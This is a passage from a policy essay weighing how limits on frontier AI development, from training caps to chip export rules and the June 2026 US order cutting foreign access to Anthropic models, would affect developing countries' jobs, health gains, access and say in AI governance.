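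A cap would also leave today's models in attackers' hands, including open-weight models that nobody can recall. It could even prolong some dangers. A UN scientific panel found that existing models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and stronger models might do better. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. So restraint would spare poor countries these harms mainly if the next models would help attackers more than defenders, and if governments used the extra time. Better data would help to settle this. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at Bridgetown, asked countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

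### Call centers and other outsourced work

AI could also hurt poorer countries even if it causes no accidents. It can do much of the office work that India and the Philippines sell abroad, such as answering customers' questions and processing invoices. If the workers it replaces can't find jobs that pay as well, slowing AI development would protect their incomes for a while. In most forecasts, AI also raises incomes by a larger percentage in rich countries than in poor ones, so slowing it would keep the gap between them from widening as fast.

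Outsourcing employs nearly 6 million people in India, where it makes up about 7% of GDP, and about 2 million in the Philippines, where it makes up more than 8%, according to a Chinese news report (Huang, 2026, *AI冲击亚洲外包产业*).

Global call center employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing.

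Workers who leave seldom move into better-paid jobs. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs in these middle-income countries go into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Call centers have also given women and young people a way into formal work, so the damage could extend to people who never get a first job.

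The Philippines doesn't fit this picture so far. Its contact centers and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both sets of figures can be right, because employment can grow in one country while the global total falls, especially if companies in rich countries close their own call centers and move some of the work to Manila. The Philippine count also includes back-office work.

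AI might even help offshore workers compete. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an automatic translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI now makes it easier to trade labour across languages too. Punongbayan mentions a study in which AI assistance let support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. But if customers want only slightly more support, firms would need fewer workers to provide it.

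Punongbayan warns that employment might have grown faster without AI. The Philippine industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. But the old target was probably too ambitious anyway, since it would have required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025. Proposed American limits on offshore call centers could also be discouraging expansion. The slowdown is clearer in India, where Huang reports that the top IT companies added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 fiscal year, compared with thousands in the same period a year earlier.

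As a rough estimate, if AI took away a fifth of the Philippine industry's income, the country would lose about 1.6% of GDP before any displaced workers found other jobs. In the IMF's model, AI raises GDP in emerging Asia by 3.0% in the high case and 1.0% in the low case, so the loss could cancel about half of the gain in the high case and all of it in the low case. Most poor countries sell far less office work abroad, so they have less to fear.

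A training cap would protect only some of these jobs. Current models can already answer routine calls, and companies would keep installing them. TP, one of the largest call center operators, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. A cap would mostly protect more skilled jobs that today's AI can't do, such as financial analysis and complex customer support. Punongbayan hopes Filipino workers will move into these jobs.

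### Whether a narrower gap helps anyone

Saving a worker's job in Manila makes that worker better off, but narrowing the income gap between countries may not benefit anyone. In the WTO's benchmark scenario, AI raises average income from $80,000 to $91,200 in one country and from $1,500 to $1,620 in another, so the richer country goes from 53 times as rich as the poorer one to 56 times. A limit that took away both gains would restore the old ratio, but it would leave people in the poorer country $120 worse off on average.

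Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one way, because it would make sighted and blind people equal. Parfit thought many people would find this absurd. He described an alternative, the priority view, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are, however well others are doing. Someone who holds this view has no reason to take $120 from the poor in order to take $11,200 from the rich.

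An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several, so blinding the sighted to make everyone equal would be better in one way but terrible overall. This reply is consistent, but it gives little support to restraint, because equality would have to matter enough to outweigh losses to poor people.

A better reply to the levelling-down objection is that it does not apply where the gap itself makes the poor worse off in absolute terms. If hospital wages in London rise because AI makes Britain richer, more Nigerian nurses may leave for London, and a Nigerian patient gets worse care despite having $120 more. Richer countries can also outbid poorer ones for scarce medicines or chips. The forecasts give little indication of how large these losses would be.

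Power is harder to deal with, because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. According to allAfrica, Guterres warned in Bridgetown that AI is driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", and in a public conversation with Mottley he described power moving from states to a few companies and people. A country might reasonably give up some income to avoid depending on a foreign company for its courts and hospitals. But a cap would protect the country only if it weakened that company's position, and a leading company might benefit from a rule that stops others from overtaking it.

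### The people who would die waiting

The case for speed starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk those alive today should accept for a chance of much longer and better lives. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, which makes his argument for moving fairly quickly more surprising. In outline:

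1. If superintelligence goes well, it will cure diseases and reverse ageing.
2. Anyone who dies before it arrives misses those benefits for good.
3. People who are old or sick have less time to wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose if it goes badly.
4. They should therefore accept more risk to get it sooner, and so should a policy that gives priority to the worst off.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when:

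*(1 − risk of failure) × years left after success > years left without superintelligence*

With 1,400 and 40 years, the launch is worth it at any risk below 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the prize:

| Average years left after success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 45 | 11% |
| 41 | 2% |

Bostrom also allows for life becoming better as well as longer. In the 60-year case, someone whose life would become twice as good should accept a risk of up to 67% instead of 33%. Poor people's lives may have more room for such an improvement than comfortable people's, so on this reasoning the poor should be willing to accept more risk.

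In a second version, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about eight months. The best wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%. In more elaborate versions, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pause for some months or a few years, when researchers can test the actual system.

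In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. The word fits Bostrom's advice about the years before superintelligence becomes possible, but it fits the pause afterward poorly. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire and says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to count future generations. The models include only people alive today. If future generations are counted, extinction is far worse, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile. Another common objection is that a catastrophe would kill the same sick and poor people whom faster AI development is supposed to save. The models already include those deaths, so the objection holds only if the risk is very high or the gain is much smaller than 1,400 years.

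The timing model also makes waiting look deadlier than it is. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, it assumes that 2.5% of them die every year, which would be over 200 million people. The actual figure is about 62 million a year, or 0.75%, because most people alive are still far from old age. If the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises as today's population ages, the best wait in the 20% example is about ten years instead of eight months.

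Bostrom's claim that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, is also doubtful. His own shortcut for the world average, life expectancy at birth minus median age, gives roughly 46 years in low-income countries (65 − 19) and 40 years in high-income countries (81 − 41). So the average person in a poor country may have more time to wait. Sick people everywhere have less, and within a country the poor usually die younger than the rich.

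The models also assume that a successful launch helps everyone alive, and Bostrom leaves unequal gains between countries out of the paper. Past experience gives some reason to doubt that everyone would benefit. Oral rehydration salts for diarrhoea cost well under a dollar, yet fewer than half of the children who need them get them, and diarrhoea still kills over 400,000 children under five each year. If superintelligence led to treatments that added 20 years to people's lives, but only 60% of people in poor countries received them, the average gain there would be 12 years. People in those countries would still face the same danger as everyone else, so the highest acceptable risk for them would fall from 33% to 23%.

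Superintelligence might solve the delivery problem too, or make the world so rich that treating everyone became trivial. A single injection is also easier to deliver than lifelong care. Vaccination eventually rid every country of smallpox, but that took more than 180 years from the first vaccine.

### What one must believe about the risk

The proposals under discussion are much milder than never building superintelligence. Gould and Bostock estimate that Amodei's 60-day waiting period would delay it by 126 days. About 21 million people would die in that time, roughly 0.26% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who puts that chance at 10% might find such a reduction plausible, but it is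 impossible if the chance is only 0.1% to begin with.

Extinction would be equally final in rich and poor countries, so any difference in the net effect of restraint would come from the benefits they forgo. Malaria is the clearest case in which poor countries would forgo more. If a year's delay in AI held back a vaccine that could save 300,000 lives a year, the extra deaths would equal about one in 4,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. The region would still be better off if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 4,000. If better AI would also have prevented all other deaths there, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than about one in 130.

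For smaller disasters, a country's net cost from restraint also depends on how badly the disaster would hurt it. In the WTO's benchmark scenario, a two-year delay costs the richer country 1.9% of its income in 2040 and the poorer one 1.1%. Suppose the delay also makes a major AI-assisted attack that year 10 percentage points less likely. If the attack would cost the poorer country 10% of its income and the richer one 5%, the delay's expected net cost is 0.1% of income for the poorer country and 1.4% for the richer one. The poorer country would have the higher net cost only if the attack's damage, as a share of national income, were more than 8 percentage points greater in the richer country.

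That could happen in a cyberattack, because rich countries do almost everything by computer. It seems less likely in a pandemic that closes schools and markets, since poor governments can't afford to support people for long. Welfare weights make any net loss in a poor country count for more, but they don't change whether the country gains or loses overall, because they apply to its avoided losses as well as its forgone income.

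All of this assumes that restraint lowers the risk. If dangerous training moved to another country, or if a limit came too late to matter, poor countries would forgo the benefits and still face the same dangers.

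## When limits on AI become limits on access for other countries

A government can accept that slower AI development would make its people safer but object to who sets the pace. Pakistan took this position on 23 September 2026, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which France had called. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, took calls to pace frontier AI seriously but warned, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Gatekeeping here means that a few states or companies use safety limits to control others' access to AI.

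Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports Dar's argument that existing divides will widen if a few actors set the pace while restrictions hold others back, and that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of exclusion. Dar wanted humans to control the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, and did not oppose limits as such. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025) reports a related complaint from a year earlier, when Pakistan's defence minister warned the Council that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly".

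The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading states and their companies will write the rules for frontier AI.
2. Those rules will freeze countries in their present positions.
3. Countries that are behind will then need the leaders' permission to use or build advanced AI.
4. Pacing will therefore shut them out, whatever its supporters intend.

The first premise is largely true so far. The AI company employees who called for pacing in July addressed the US government, and the September accord was between President Trump and the heads of American companies. Amodei's plan brings in authoritarian governments only after democracies have agreed among themselves. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the Council meeting that talks on AI "cannot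 be allowed to drift toward global governance". If the United States will not write the rules with other countries, Americans alone will decide the rules for American companies.

But leaders can write rules that mainly bind themselves. For example, a 60-day wait before a company uses its newest model for AI research does no direct harm to a company in Lahore, so the objection depends on how the rules affect everyone else.

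### Capping the leaders or restricting the followers

Suppose the leaders are 12 months ahead of a follower and both normally advance at the same speed. The table shows what different limits would do over two years, measured in months of normal progress:

| Limit | Leaders advance | Follower advances | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Cap at the leaders' present level | 0 | 12, then stops | 0 |
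| Only the leaders slow to half speed | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Everyone slows to half speed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Access limit halves the follower's speed | 24 | 12 | 24 |

Limiting other countries' access to AI widens the gap between leaders and followers. Slowing the leaders' own progress would probably also slow followers that learn by copying them, but it would widen the gap only if the followers slowed down more.

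Under a cap, a Brazilian company with a model as good as its American and Chinese competitors' might still struggle to sell it, because those competitors would keep their data centers, customers and engineers. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, supports a temporary pause but worries that American and Chinese companies could use it to preserve their lead. Mithun MK urges India to pair restraint with wider access, public computing and local-language systems.

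Enforcement is a bigger problem for followers. Anyone with enough chips could break a training cap, so the countries enforcing it might refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out of the agreement or couldn't show how they were using their chips. The cap could then limit those countries' access too, and Dar would be right even if nobody had set out to exclude Pakistan.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

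The United States came close to rationing chips for most of the world in January 2025. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that sorted countries into three groups. The administration wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries, and to keep the largest training centers in the United States and its close allies.

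| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | Few limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland and Switzerland | A ceiling per country of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, through 2027 |
| 3 | About two dozen countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

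Countries in the second group could get chips beyond the ceiling in several ways. A customer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and those chips didn't count toward the ceiling. A government could double its country's ceiling by signing an agreement with the US government. Companies that met American security standards could apply for much larger allowances, and approved American cloud companies could put up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one of these countries.

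The ceiling would hardly have affected the poorest countries. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 50,000 chips cost $1.5 billion, which is more than a tenth of Malawi's yearly national income. A Malawian university would have stayed well within the licence-free limit.

India had more to lose because the ceiling was not adjusted for population. It allowed about 3 chips per 100,000 people in India and about 550 in Switzerland. The Indian government's AI programme had lined up only about 18,700 chips by the end of January 2025, but the conglomerate Reliance was planning a three-gigawatt data center that could house about two million.

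Even so, the ceiling would have left India enough chips to train good models. Running at 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s do about 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. By Epoch AI's estimates, they could match the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, in about three days and the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 in nine or ten months. Serving AI to 1.4 billion people would have been harder. American cloud companies could have supplied the extra computing from data centers in India, but Indian hospitals and banks would then have relied on companies that needed US government approval. For a large developing country, the rule therefore fits the third premise quite well.

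The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. One reason it gave was that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. For the rest of the year, it negotiated with individual countries instead of creating another worldwide system. In November it authorized sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, or their equivalent, to one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia. It also had a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are better than the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

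This deal-based approach was looser than the Diffusion Rule, but not necessarily fairer to poor countries. Under the rule, a country in the second group at least knew its limit. When access depends on a deal, it goes to countries with something to offer, such as the Gulf states' money and cheap energy. A government with neither may be allowed to buy chips but get no help obtaining them.

### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

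A chip shortage takes months or years to hold a country back, whereas a company can switch off a closed model in minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, publicly because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. The company gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

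Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) names the eleven partners that joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. The programme grew to roughly 200 organizations, and by early June it had admitted some Indian government agencies and companies, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026).

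On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from a newer, related one, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the company could not practically sort users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. By several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models. The Diffusion Rule would have covered the weights of the most powerful closed models as a class, but companies never had to comply with it.

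Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco still had the earlier Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency had lost access. Mitchell, in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026), notes that Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organizations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's work with Anthropic in the meantime as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. Users in other countries, such as those in Nairobi, have no part in setting that test.

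The episode supports the third premise, with two qualifications. First, the order treated people from rich and poor countries alike, Germans as well as Kenyans. Second, most users had alternatives. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and some customers switched to Chinese ones. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that the startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, thought the order promoted China's open models to the rest of the world. In the long run, that could replace dependence on Washington with some dependence on Beijing.

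In early July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that existing models could handle about 60–70% of the security testing India had planned for its critical systems. India was negotiating with the United States for access to a model that could do the rest. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) describes American export restrictions as a key hurdle. This seems to conflict with the June report that Indian agencies already had access. Perhaps the order cut them off, or perhaps the first group didn't include the agencies that needed the model most.

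CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, did get Mythos later in the year. The agency used it with limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. By then, the government had begun planning AI infrastructure under domestic control so that future restrictions would do less damage. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that this planning began after the June order.

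### Reasons to keep a dangerous model scarce

There is a strong case for keeping a model like Mythos from most people at first. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can use it before defenders have fixed anything. Each additional user also makes a leak more likely. If each organization independently has a chance *p* of letting an attacker in, and *n* organizations have access:

*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

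With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per organization, the risk is 18% for 200 organizations and 63% for 1,000.

People outside the programme benefit too. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw found through the programme, a hospital in Blantyre can install the fix without using Mythos. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that the programme has found more than 10,000 flaws. A poor country may therefore be safer if Anthropic restricts the model than if it sells it to everyone, even though the country's own agencies have to wait for access.

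This reasoning justifies a small group, but gives little guidance on which countries its members should come from. In the example, adding ten Indian agencies as careful as the existing members would raise the risk of a leak from 18% to 19%. Excluding them could leave flaws in software that only India uses. Smaller countries could have more trouble joining. Free Press Journal reports that the programme targets systems affecting more than 100 million users, and only about 16 countries have that many people. If Anthropic applies that threshold strictly, Malawi's tax system would not qualify.

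A government might still have good reasons to exclude some foreign agencies, because spies can also use a tool that helps defenders find flaws. The US government can't be sure what another country's intelligence service would do with Mythos, and a leak or misuse abroad is harder to investigate.

The June order is harder to defend on the public evidence. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says the government gave no details of its concern, which Anthropic understood to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If the government had no other evidence, barring foreigners improved safety very little. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than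 it disclosed. But a country that lost access had no way to check and nobody to appeal to. The transparent legal process that Anthropic wants for blocking unsafe models would answer part of Pakistan's complaint if foreign users could take part in it.

### What the nuclear bargain gave India

India's position resembles Pakistan's. George (2025), speaking for India in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, told the Security Council that access to "technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted", but supported collective rules for military AI. The distinction between peaceful and military uses is also central to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither India nor Pakistan has signed.

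The treaty took effect in 1970. It recognized as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline for them to give up their weapons. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognized every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology "without discrimination". Members in a position to help agreed to do so, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

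India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign, because the treaty divided countries permanently into two classes. India's negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, argued in 1967 that other countries might tolerate a form of apartheid in nuclear weapons, but not in peaceful development. A more immediate reason was China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states.

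In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common conditions for sales. From 1992 the group required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which India refused to do.

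The controls set back India's nuclear power program considerably. India planned to have 10 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3, although shortages of money and slow construction also contributed. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity, largely for lack of uranium. That year, after the United States lobbied heavily, the suppliers exempted India from the inspection rule, and it could buy uranium abroad again. Pakistan has never received an exemption. South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1975, bought foreign reactors, learned to build its own and now gets about 30% of its electricity from them.

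### How far the comparison carries over to AI

All three premises of the gatekeeping objection fit the nuclear case. The leading powers largely wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its 1967 cut-off fixed who could have weapons, and India needed the suppliers' permission to buy fuel. That permission depended on politics as well as safety, since the United States pushed for the 2008 exemption partly to build closer ties with India.

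AI has similar choke points. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. When India was excluded after 1974, it built its own reactors, and it similarly responded to the June order by planning its own AI infrastructure. A supplier that refuses to sell may delay a buyer for years but end up with less influence over it.

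The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leaders keep their weapons and barred other countries from getting them. A training cap would instead stop the leaders first and leave followers free to approach the same ceiling. The Diffusion Rule was closer to the treaty, because it gave allies nearly free access and set ceilings for others. But it gave those other countries no right to the technology comparable to the one in Article IV of the treaty, only exceptions that Washington could change.

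Peaceful use is also harder to separate from military use in AI than in nuclear technology, where inspectors can weigh uranium and check whether any is missing. India asked for Mythos to test its own payment systems, which takes the same skill that an attacker would use against another country's. India's principle that development should be free of restrictions works well for a maths tutor or a monsoon forecast, but it doesn't settle what to do about a model that can break into banks' computer systems.

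An AI supplier has more power over users of its closed models than a reactor supplier has over its customers. The reactor Canada supplied kept running for 36 years after the 1974 test, while Fable 5 stopped working within hours of the American letter. But an AI supplier has almost no power over people who have already downloaded open-weight models.

Finally, a country without access to the best closed models can use open-weight ones, just as a country without enough uranium can burn coal or build dams. As long as companies keep publishing open-weight models, limiting access to closed ones will do the most harm in work such as finding software flaws, where being a few months behind can mean that an attacker finds a flaw first.

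## What governments have said and signed since the New Delhi summit

Governments rarely cite forgone benefits when they object to limits on AI. Of the eight developing countries that Jahangir and Hendrix quote from the UN meetings of September 2026, only Nigeria clearly made that argument. Most of the others asked for access to AI or a say in its rules, as Pakistan did when it warned about gatekeeping. The United States and China, whose companies a training cap would stop first, refused most firmly to slow down.

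### The New Delhi Declaration

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first held in a developing country. It ended with the New Delhi Declaration, reprinted in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). The signatories agreed that countries need affordable AI resources and good internet connections, and that open-source applications can help useful tools spread. They also supported retraining workers and reducing AI's energy use.

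The signatories agreed on no limits, and the words "risk" and "safety" don't appear in the text. In the passage on security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that "enable innovation", but don't mention testing, capability thresholds or export controls. At the first summit, 28 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, had warned in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

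The promises about access are hardly stronger. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the signatories "take note" of six initiatives, including a charter for spreading AI resources more widely. In UN usage, taking note expresses neither approval nor disapproval. So the US government's June order to Anthropic did not break any promise made in New Delhi.

The New Delhi statement's weak wording helps explain why the United States signed it. At the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. A year earlier, the United States and Britain had both refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit. The lack of limits in the New Delhi text therefore doesn't show that developing countries opposed them, because the United States, which had the most to lose from limits, didn't want them.

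Counts of the endorsers range from 86 to 91. Bhavsar's headline refers to 88 countries, but the 88 in the article includes international organizations, including the EU. The count of 86 probably leaves out two international organizations, and 91 probably includes governments that endorsed the text after the summit. The exact number matters little because the text isn't binding.

### Geneva, Shanghai and the BRICS group

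The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The General Assembly had created it a year earlier so that every member state could discuss civilian uses of AI. Each meeting ends with a summary by its two chairs instead of a negotiated agreement, so no government had to accept or reject a limit on AI there.

The Dialogue's main achievement so far may be attendance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. He can't have meant this literally. If 86 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February, at most 107 of the UN's 193 members could have been newcomers in July. But he is right that many countries have been left out. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none of seven prominent international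 AI initiatives.

China drew developing countries into a different kind of body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Kazakhstan and Russia among the founders. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian signatories.

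The organization's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Governments may have joined because they wanted Chinese technology or good relations with Beijing, whatever they thought about AI. Their membership is a poor guide to whether they would accept a cap, because the agreement calls for cooperation and China does not propose a cap.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has taken a similar position. In a July 2025 statement on AI, its leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and stressed access, training and national sovereignty. The group met again in September 2026, the same month that the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slowdown. In a column on the meeting, Mithun MK faulted BRICS for missing that warning.

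But the members don't all agree about control. Later that month, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed an appeal for stricter oversight of frontier models, but Brazil, Russia, India and China were not among its first signatories.

### What eleven governments said at the UN in September

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Jahangir and Hendrix collected remarks by 11 governments other than China and what they call the Western AI powers, including a remark by Pakistan in the Security Council. The table sorts these remarks by what each government wanted and whether it objected to limits because of lost benefits. Income groups follow the World Bank's July 2025 classification.

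| Government | Income group | Main point | Objects because of lost benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | Rejects "paranoia" about AI | Yes |
| Argentina | Upper-middle | No regulation in advance | Partly, but mainly defends freedom to innovate |
| Pakistan | Lower-middle | Pacing without gatekeeping | Partly, but takes pacing seriously |
| India | Lower-middle | Each country's right to build its own models | Not directly |
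| DR Congo | Low | No "intelligence divide", and a fund for skills and equipment | No |
| Bangladesh | Lower-middle | Technology transfer and affordable access | No |
| Barbados | High | Rules that every state can help shape | No |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | A role for Africa in setting the rules | No |
| Türkiye | Upper-middle | A UN convention on AI | No |
| South Korea | High | A global hub so that everyone gets the basic benefits | No |
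| Japan | High | Builds on existing international principles | No |

A sample of 11 is small, and Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a sentence or two from most speeches, so a minister may have made the argument elsewhere in a speech. But journalists tend to pick out striking remarks, and an outright rejection of limits is more striking than a request for training funds, so they are less likely to have passed over many other speeches like Nigeria's.

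#### Nigeria and Argentina

Vice President Kashim Shettima, who delivered the Nigerian president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform health care, education, farming, government and productivity. His claim about the benefits is close to the first step in the objection to restraint, which is that developing countries expect large gains from AI.

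Shettima objected to alarm about AI, though, not to a particular policy. Nigeria might refuse a ten-year training cap but accept a rule that makes American companies test their models. Many of the improvements he listed could also start with existing tools, which a cap would leave in place. The speech is better evidence that Nigeria's leaders dislike alarm about AI than that they have worked out what their country would lose under a cap.

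Argentina's president, Javier Milei, gave a different reason. He argued that control over innovation means giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". His government promises to give tax incentives, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and not to regulate in advance.

Milei would presumably make the same case about most industries. But Argentina also has a financial interest in fast AI development, because it wants to host data centers. In October 2025, OpenAI and an Argentine energy company announced plans for a project there worth up to $25 billion. A cap that reduced demand for new data centers could deprive Argentina of that investment, even if all its clinics and schools kept their AI tools. The forecasts of gains from using AI don't include this kind of loss.

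#### DR Congo, Bangladesh, India and Barbados

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She also objected to standards that these countries had little part in writing. In the General Assembly, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka linked AI infrastructure to cobalt. Her country mines roughly 70% of the world's supply.

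Most Congolese would lose little from a training cap at present, because only about a fifth of them have electricity and better models can't do much for the rest. Wagner objects to the country's place in the AI economy, selling the ore and buying the finished product. Even if an AI industry added as little to income as the WTO's simulations suggest, a government might still want one for the skills and bargaining power it brings.

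Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, called for technology transfer, training and affordable access to keep the digital divide from becoming an AI divide. Rich countries could grant all of this under a cap on AI model training, but an export limit would directly obstruct it.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said countries have a right to develop their own models, defending "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." Limits on chip exports would interfere with that right sooner than a worldwide cap would. He also said AI would be part of India's partnerships with other developing countries, so India hopes to supply AI as well as use it.

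Barbados is mainly concerned with who makes the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a technology affecting every state must follow rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". She could accept quite strict limits if they were made that way. The World Bank classifies Barbados as high-income, so complaints from small countries do not always come from poor ones.

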